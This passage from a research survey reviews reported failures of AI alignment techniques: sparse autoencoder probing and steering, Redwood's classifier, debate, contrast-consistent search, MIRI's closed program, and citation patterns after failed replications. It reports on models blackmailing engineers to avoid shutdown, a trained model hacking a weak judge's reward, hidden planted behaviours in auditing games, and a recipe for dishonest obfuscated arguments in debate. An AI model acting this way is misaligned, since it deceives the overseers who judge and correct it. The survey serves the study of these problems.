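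The third advantage was the largest. SAE probes that used only the last word fragment of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last fragment. It fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that could also use the whole text. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it.

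Kantamneni and Engels could have stopped at any of these points and published a positive result in good faith. They say they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the final result more credible.

SAEs did have a few advantages. On a standard test of grammatical judgment, one SAE feature was better than logistic regression at recognizing sentences that the dataset had mislabeled. However, Kantamneni and colleagues identified these by a majority vote of three language models, and the methods were about equally accurate over all the relabeled sentences. The researchers also found dataset flaws much more easily with SAEs, because ready-made tools and descriptions existed.

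Before this work, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results on practical uses of SAEs. In one, SAE features were worse than a model's own neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, SAEs were worse than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Other groups may have tried and failed without publishing. It may also be that few had tried, since most researchers measured how well SAEs rebuilt activations and never compared them with another method on a practical task.

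There is some evidence that useful comparisons went underreported. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled that a 2023 project found that a very simple method, subtracting one group's average activation from another's, worked well for both classifying texts and steering models. The result appeared only as a figure in a broader paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that it deserved its own paper. The project did not test SAEs, but its result, if better known, would have shown people which baseline to beat.

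### AxBench and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested that baseline and many others. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they measured how well each method could detect the concept in text and how well it could steer the model to write about it. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

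| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the new method that Wu and colleagues introduced | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
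| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes clearly beat SAEs at detection but were worse at steering. A direction that separates two groups of texts does not necessarily change what the model writes.

The table also shows that detection depends heavily on which feature is chosen. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to pick features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the scores of the other methods. They had originally chosen features using automatic descriptions, which often captured individual words and missed broader ideas, and they accept that this partly explains the poor results.

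In this study, the inventors of a new method used SAEs as a baseline, so a skeptic should ask whether that baseline was weak. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that it was. They labeled SAE features by matching them with the tags people put on Stack Exchange questions, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features and labels, SAE steering came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, although prompting was still better.

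This narrows the gap less than it seems to. Jørgensen and Hansen selected their features for being good matches, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled from the whole list. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared their results with LoRA's score on the old concepts. Prompting improved when they switched to the simpler Stack Exchange labels, so LoRA might have improved too.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found another reason choosing features is hard. They trained 90 SAEs and measured how well each one's features steered and how well a language model could describe them, which had been one of the field's main signs of progress. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with easier-to-describe features also steered better about 65% of the time. Selecting features by how much they changed the model's next word improved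 steering by 53% over the previous best selection method, and among those features the correlation disappeared.

### The argument over what the failures mean

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation and posted his exchange with Nanda under the team's report. Marks argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a classifier limited to a few of its features might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Marks thought this was worth testing but had little to do with whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely.

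Marks argued that when a method that involves no interpretability performs best on a task, people should become less confident in interpretability as a whole, because the task evidently didn't need it. Marks counted a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By this reasoning, the results would count against the rest of the field as well as SAEs.

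Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for the change of mind, though an emotionally salient one. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, researchers kept finding defects in SAEs, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovering things. Nanda thought good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. Nanda would have been satisfied with an SAE probe that came close to the linear probe, and saw the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

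Marks is right that a probe with 20 features gives little evidence about completeness. But the probe on the reconstructed activation was not limited to 20 features, and it still lost accuracy on new jailbreaks. This is direct evidence that the SAEs discarded relevant information, and Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs specifically.

Nanda's argument depends on the failures being separate evidence, but they overlap. The DeepMind team, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all used Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope SAEs, so a defect in Gemma Scope could have caused several of the failures. The Llama replication and DeepMind's newly trained SAEs make this less likely. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-authored both probing studies. Together, the studies are stronger evidence than a single failure but weaker than three independent ones.

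A commenter on the post by Kantamneni and Engels added that the two had used the same layer of the model for every task. A concept might not have a clear direction at that layer, and a linear probe could compensate by combining many weak clues, while a probe with few features could not. Someone who replied agreed that the choice of layer somewhat favored the baselines but doubted that it made a big difference. Under the DeepMind post, another commenter suggested that a model's notion of harm may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. An SAE that captured the model's notion would do worse on the labels but might better predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Neither probing study tested whether SAEs have this advantage.

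The two sides ended closer together than they began. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that SAEs are like clustering algorithms, useful for making partial sense of activations but not for discovering a model's true concepts. Marks agreed and had already been using SAEs that way. Marks had not realized how many people saw SAEs as a step toward "enumerative safety", the plan to make a model safe by listing everything it represents, and accepted that those people would have to change their minds substantially.

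They still disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks estimated that only about 35% of its value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and thought most of it lies in cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolate it. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues had removed the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions, without using labels for gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than expected but the general argument still stood. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often lack the data they needed, since people could put the same effort into creating it.

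### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Later research weakened the hope for a complete list more directly than the probing studies did. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types rebuilt the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. The SAEs missed the rare directions, which is worrying for safety because a dangerous concept might seldom be active.

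Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These handicapped SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on making targeted edits to a model (0.73 against 0.72). Researchers had been treating good scores on such tests as evidence that SAEs find real concepts. The results do not show that SAEs learn nothing, because the artificial data may not closely resemble real activations and, in one version, the "random" directions could move some distance during training, but they do show that the usual scores could not have revealed such a failure.

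Researchers have kept producing new variants, such as the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features, from general to specific. Smith and colleagues thought it made real progress on absorption, a defect in which a general feature fails to respond because a more specific one has taken over part of its job. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones were only slightly better at probing, and the trend was not statistically significant. Performance can also depend on K, the number of features a TopK SAE uses for each input, and nobody knows the right K for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the true features with K at 20 but only 23.4% with K at 50.

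The strongest case for SAEs is now that they help researchers discover concepts they weren't already looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which people already know which concept they want to detect, steer or remove, while the successes come from tasks in which the goal is to find the concept. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which properties of headlines predict how many people click on them and which topics distinguish Democrats' speeches in Congress from Republicans'. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate properties, which a linear probe does not, and a simple statistical test picks out those that predict the outcome. Anthropic researchers have used closely related networks to study what a model represents while it adds numbers or after it writes the first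 line of a poem.

The distinction is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, so its agreement with those results is weak support. SAEs face strong baselines in discovery too. Ordinary probes also exposed the punctuation flaw that Kantamneni and colleagues found, and the DeepMind researcher who compared SAEs to clustering algorithms thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to the model's internals nor expensive training.

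Auditing games test a kind of discovery that matters for alignment. Researchers train a hidden behavior into a model and measure how much a tool helps someone find it. SAEs had helped auditors in an early game that Marks worked on, but Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. *AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each hiding one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model, as SAEs do, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage in finding planted behaviors carries over to behaviors that arise naturally.

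Recent comparisons with strong baselines have given mixed results. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark that tests steering a model to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3, though the two versions used different layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that SAE features beat both ordinary activations and plain text comparison at matching items in the proof language Lean 4 with their counterparts in each of three other proof languages. On matching programs across seven programming languages, though, plain text comparison beat SAE features every time.

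Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the concept is known, and with directions taken straight from the activations when the aim is to control a model. They think an SAE is more worthwhile when researchers want a reusable vocabulary for exploring many questions. Google DeepMind has also continued to release SAEs. Its later Gemma Scope 2, cited in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), provides them for a newer family of Gemma models.

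## Other alignment techniques reported to have failed

Google DeepMind's team could say fairly precisely how sparse autoencoders had fallen short because it could compare their performance with a linear probe's. Alignment researchers who report failures often have no such baseline. Some are testing ways to supervise AI systems that don't exist yet, and others are looking for a theory. Several have still publicly reported that a technique did not work.

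### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2021 Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, tried to make a language model continue passages of fan fiction without describing injuries, and to do so with extremely high reliability. The researchers treated this as practice for high-stakes settings, where a single failure by a powerful AI system could be catastrophic.

In a 2022 paper, the Redwood team (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a continuation described an injury, and discarded every continuation that scored above a strict threshold. On ordinary passages, only about 0.003% of the continuations that got through described an injury. To remove the remaining failures, they used adversarial training. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but fooled the classifier, with help from a tool that suggested which words to replace, and the researchers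 retrained the classifier on those passages. They reported that this made the classifier harder to fool.

One of the numbers that Redwood publicized shrank when somebody questioned it. With the tool, a contractor could fool the original classifier every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Redwood compared this with the cost of finding failures by random sampling, and put the tool ahead by a factor of about 1,000. A reader pointed out that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When the team ran that comparison, the tool made contractors about twice as fast. (The researchers guessed that it helped more with the most blatant failures.)

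A few months after its first account, Redwood posted a reassessment on the Alignment Forum. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly chosen passages or removed even the blatant failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The classifier had also learned little from the contractors' work. About 79% of the tool-assisted passages in the training data described injuries, but at an ordinary threshold of 50% the classifier rated more than 99% of such passages in the validation data as harmless.

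The team added a note to its first post saying that the post had been too positive. It did not think it had demonstrated a negative result either, because its own choices could explain the failure. The models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team told its contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so most of them wrote borderline cases. It also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. The failure belongs in Lee's ambiguous class, though the list of probable mistakes would help anyone who wanted to try again.

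The team also had doubts about the task. A classifier that misses an injury because it misunderstands the story isn't capable enough, so a bigger model might have fixed many of the failures without teaching anybody much about alignment. The researchers moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check. Outside critics later understood that Redwood had largely cancelled the adversarial training project.

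### Debate and arguments that nobody can check

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two such systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a person, or a weaker model, judges. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent.

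*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with human debaters and judges. When debaters defending wrong answers found ways to cheat, the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers added cross-examination, which lets an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. But they found no rule that would stop what they called obfuscated arguments.

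In an obfuscated argument, a debater defends a wrong answer with a long chain of reasoning in which only a few steps are false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the two cases look similar to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing such arguments. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000, so at least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't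 know which. The judge is also unlikely to find it. If an argument has one mistake in 500 steps, a judge who checks five steps at random will catch it 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large non-prime number whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X either. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could identify a false one for any X could factor the number. The example is artificial, and a judge might learn to distrust arguments like it. But Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no obvious way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

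Barnes and Christiano came to expect less from debate. Earlier theory, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, had suggested that debate could reward the right answer whenever there was an argument for it in which a person could understand each step, even if the whole argument was too long to read. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

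Christiano co-invented debate, so this was a self-reported failure, about two years after the original proposal. Irving and others had raised the general problem earlier. The new finding was how often a dishonest person could exploit it in ordinary language.

The report also gave theorists a precise problem to solve. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up, explains that natural ways of breaking a question into smaller ones still have this problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute has since described a theoretical answer called prover-estimator debate, in which one debater divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. One commenter was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this family of methods.

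### Debates with human judges

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked the more basic question of whether arguments for both sides help a judge at all. They hired experienced writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each argument came with short quotations from the story. 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. The workers did best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments did not help.

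Parrish and colleagues thought the debate might have been too short, since neither writer had responded to the other. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes per judgment. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 16 judges the study could have missed a modest benefit.

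Both titles state the result, and the first paper says that it is not strong evidence against the general usefulness of debate. Its caution was justified, because other researchers have since found conditions in which debate helps:

- Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Later researchers got weaker or less consistent results when judges had the same information as the debaters.
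- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on people who judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.
- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar technologies, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Consultancy did not help.

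Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the experiment gives no real evidence of a carry-over. The results were mixed when language models judged the debates. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

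Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple ways of helping people evaluate an AI system that they knew was usually right, and found no overall advantage for either. In one study, reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model improved people's accuracy on questions that the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight, but not overall. They also reanalyzed a 2022 study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to the result, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

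Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon or padding. The tricks moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one language model, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. However, training a debater to win would also select for tricks that work.

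*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the uneven results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true of the other two. Rebuttals added almost nothing to a single critique, much as counter-arguments had not helped Parrish and colleagues' judges. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that their diagnosis does not carry over well to debates with assigned sides, so it can't establish why the 2022 experiments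 failed.

By 2026 researchers were also using debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers would have given 77.3%.

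An early version of the method in the same paper failed. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer critiques, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also keeps the critic from explaining complicated points. They could easily have mentioned the word limit without explaining why they needed it.

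### Finding out what a model knows

Debate depends on a judge, whether a person or a model. In late 2022 a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) seemed to show that researchers could do without one by reading a model's knowledge from its activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS uses this in four steps:

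1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself no longer separates them.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
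4. Adjust the probe, without any correct answers, to minimize the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The expression in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term keeps the probe from giving 50% to everything.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues then misled one model by first showing it a series of wrong answers. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. This result was attractive for alignment because it suggested that researchers might one day detect when a model's output contradicted what it internally represented as true.

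A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), by a mostly Google DeepMind team, proved that the formula does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the square bracket h − h = 0, and the other term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect score even when the property has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

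The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could represent them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had CCS classify movie reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). In a substantial share of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, CCS perfectly separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts.

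Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real data do not end in "Banana" or "Shed". In a more realistic test, they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character named Alice, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion. An alignment researcher would worry about this version because a model may represent what many different people believe, and CCS offers no way to distinguish those beliefs from the model's own.

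A simple baseline had also done nearly as well from the start. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which data vary most, without using logical consistency. When applied to the differences between the paired activations, it was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, according to a 2023 analysis that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Burns and colleagues had written that the top principal component often finds the truth. The original paper therefore contained evidence that the logical formula contributed little, though its title and abstract gave readers no reason to look for it.

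*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a later method that does without human labels. It searches for the set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset that is most consistent and predictable according to the model. The paper includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the researchers chose to prefer poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems. This is unsurprising, since the model had no way of knowing the researchers' preference, but it shows that the method can recover only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

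In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tested methods of this kind on datasets that reproduce three realistic difficulties. They published the results on Anthropic's alignment blog as *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and in a paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One difficulty, which Farquhar and colleagues had found earlier, is that a dataset may contain features more prominent to the model than truth. The paper describes math problems with such features added to each prompt. The team also tried two ideas of its own, combining several predictors and combining label-free methods with training on easy problems that people can check. These sometimes did better than other approaches, but no technique did reliably well on all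 three difficulties. This is a rare published negative result about new methods.

### MIRI's closed research program

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a new line of research to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems produced by gradient descent. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its executive director Nate Soares announced that most of this work would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

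This was a deliberate file drawer, and Soares gave several reasons for it:

- A better theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody can easily predict which insights would.
- Researchers who worried about this were holding back from whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nobody would share the ideas.
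- Writing for outsiders takes time, and MIRI felt it was in a hurry.
- The ideas were still half-formed and of little use to anyone else.

Soares also acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism, and convince donors that its work deserved support. Other researchers would lose the benefit of its insights, and keeping secrets takes effort. Soares expected to offset some of the recruiting difficulty and was not very worried about slowing down others, but thought MIRI would probably face the remaining drawbacks in full. When Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences.

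Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the work had made less progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year, so this was a large effort for alignment research at the time.

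MIRI deserves credit for reporting the failure, and for doing so plainly. But the update gives almost no evidence for its verdict. It does not describe any specific approach that MIRI tried or how far each one got. Another researcher who wants to build alignable AI on new foundations can learn from it that a capable group gave up, but not which ideas to avoid. Outsiders also have no way to tell which of the three candidate causes explains the failure.

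The risk of speeding up AI development is a weaker reason to withhold failures than successes, because a failed approach is less likely to help someone build a more powerful system, though it can still yield useful partial results. MIRI's policy did not distinguish between the two. It also called for a specific safety benefit before release, whereas the main benefit of publishing a failure is to save time for people MIRI might not know.

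MIRI's public record also gave a misleading picture of its research. In the 2020 update, MIRI highlighted published work on theories of agency and of reasoning under uncertainty, but warned that its public research was "unrepresentative" of the whole. Its papers contained a modest number of theoretical results and gave no sign of its largest project.

The update did not end the policy, but over the next few years MIRI's staff tried to share more of their thinking, because they had become less sure which path was best and had come to believe that more candid discussion across the field would help. Among other things, they released a 2017 draft almost unedited. It had stayed unpublished for years partly because they had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with.

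### Methods that failed in a company's own training

A technique can also succeed in a laboratory test and fail when a company tries to use it. The online summary *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had AI agents do alignment research. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would with perfect labels. Human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

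When Anthropic tried the agents' best method in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was only about half a point and not statistically significant. The summary attributes the failure to tricks that worked only on the models in the laboratory test. The agents had also kept the best of many attempts, which probably inflated the laboratory score.

Anthropic has also acknowledged a failure in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall that AI models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic found the problem in Claude 4 when it assessed the models' alignment during training. The paper goes on to explain what the company changed, so it follows the common pattern of reporting a weakness in an old method to introduce a new one. Anthropic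 would have had less reason to write the paper if it had found no remedy.

### How the failures came to light

| Technique | Who reported the failure, and where | Time since the work began | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood's injury classifier | The team itself, in a forum post | About a year | Several probable mistakes |
| Debate, because of obfuscated arguments | Barnes and Christiano, in a forum post | About two years | A precise mechanism |
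| Debate, for reading comprehension | Parrish and colleagues, in two papers | About four years | Only guesses |
| Contrast-consistent search | Farquhar and colleagues, in a paper | About a year after publication | A proof and experiments |
| MIRI's 2017 research program | MIRI, in a strategy update and newsletter | More than three years | Three candidates, none confirmed |
| New ideas for label-free methods | Canavan and colleagues, in a paper and a blog post | In the first publication | Tests built around known difficulties |
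| The AI agents' training method | Anthropic, together with the successful test | In the first publication | Tricks specific to the test models |

Most of these reports, like the one on sparse autoencoders, came from people who had worked on the technique. They had the most to lose, but they also knew things that outsiders could not. Outsiders would not have known that Redwood had retrained the classifier only once, and they could not have reported MIRI's failure at all. They could test CCS because Burns and colleagues had published the method and the code.

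Forum posts and papers also carried different information. Redwood expressed regret about its tone and listed its suspected mistakes in a post, while its paper mainly reported a technique that had improved a classifier. A reviewer counting negative results among published papers would probably have counted the project as a success. The paper format did help the CCS critique, because it gave Farquhar and colleagues room for proofs, experiments on three models and comparisons with other methods.

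The failures with a clear explanation seem to have been more useful to other researchers. Theorists have worked on obfuscated arguments for years, and Canavan and colleagues built a dataset around the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues identified. Nothing comparable seems to have followed from MIRI's statement. But seven cases are far too few to establish a rule, and a method defined by a formula is also easier to diagnose than a search for new foundations.

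The table includes only reported failures, so it can't show how often alignment techniques fail. It probably also makes failures seem more likely to come to light than they are. Nearly all of these techniques had attracted attention before they failed, which gave their inventors a reason to correct the record and outsiders a reason to check. Neither reason applies when a researcher spends three months on a failed idea that nobody has heard of.

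A few organizations also produced most of the reports. Kenton and Shah worked on both the critique of CCS and the debate training paper, and Rajamanoharan worked on the debate training paper and Google DeepMind's report about sparse autoencoders. The table therefore partly reflects which groups tend to publish failures. If a company has never reported that one of its alignment methods failed, that is probably because it does not publish such results.

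## What happens after a failure is reported

The case for publishing failures depends on readers changing what they believe or work on. Psychologists and economists have studied whether this happens by tracking how often researchers cite a finding after an attempt to replicate it fails.

### Failed findings keep most of their citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had collected 153 more citations on average than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap stayed about the same after the projects published their results. Of about 2,000 later papers that cited a failed finding, only 12% acknowledged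 the failure.

A paper that found nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones suggests that reviewers hold interesting results to a lower standard, though the researchers could not test this. A 2024 blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, criticizes the paper for sorting replications into passes and failures by a significance threshold. One reader of the post offered a simpler explanation, that surprising results are more often flukes and also attract more attention. The link between citations and failure to replicate may not be general, since *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations do not predict whether a finding replicates.

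For someone deciding whether to publish a failure, it matters more whether the original paper's citations fall afterwards, and the evidence on this is mixed. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that they received 14% fewer citations than they otherwise would have (about 21 instead of 24). The shortfall grew over time. Psychologists were also criticizing their field's older methods in those years, so Clark and colleagues could not be sure that the failed replications caused the decline.

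In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) used a better comparison group. They matched 204 economics papers, about half of which a later replication had refuted, with papers from the same year and field whose citations had followed nearly the same path year by year. They found no sign that the refuted papers lost citations relative to their matches. For a 2026 conference talk, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, a team including Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler ran a similar analysis using a database of more than 1,000 replications from different fields.

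Even a 14% decline in citations is small compared with how much a good replication should change people's minds. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, cite an estimate that a failed replication in psychology should lower the median probability that a hypothesis is true from 56% to 6%. They conclude that researchers update their beliefs only to a limited extent. Citations are an imperfect measure of belief, since people also cite a paper for its method or out of habit. But researchers do respond when a journal retracts a paper. Coupé and Reed cite two studies in which retracted biomedical papers received 65% and 69% fewer citations per year than similar papers. The main machine learning conferences have no procedure for retracting papers.

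### Who admits the failure

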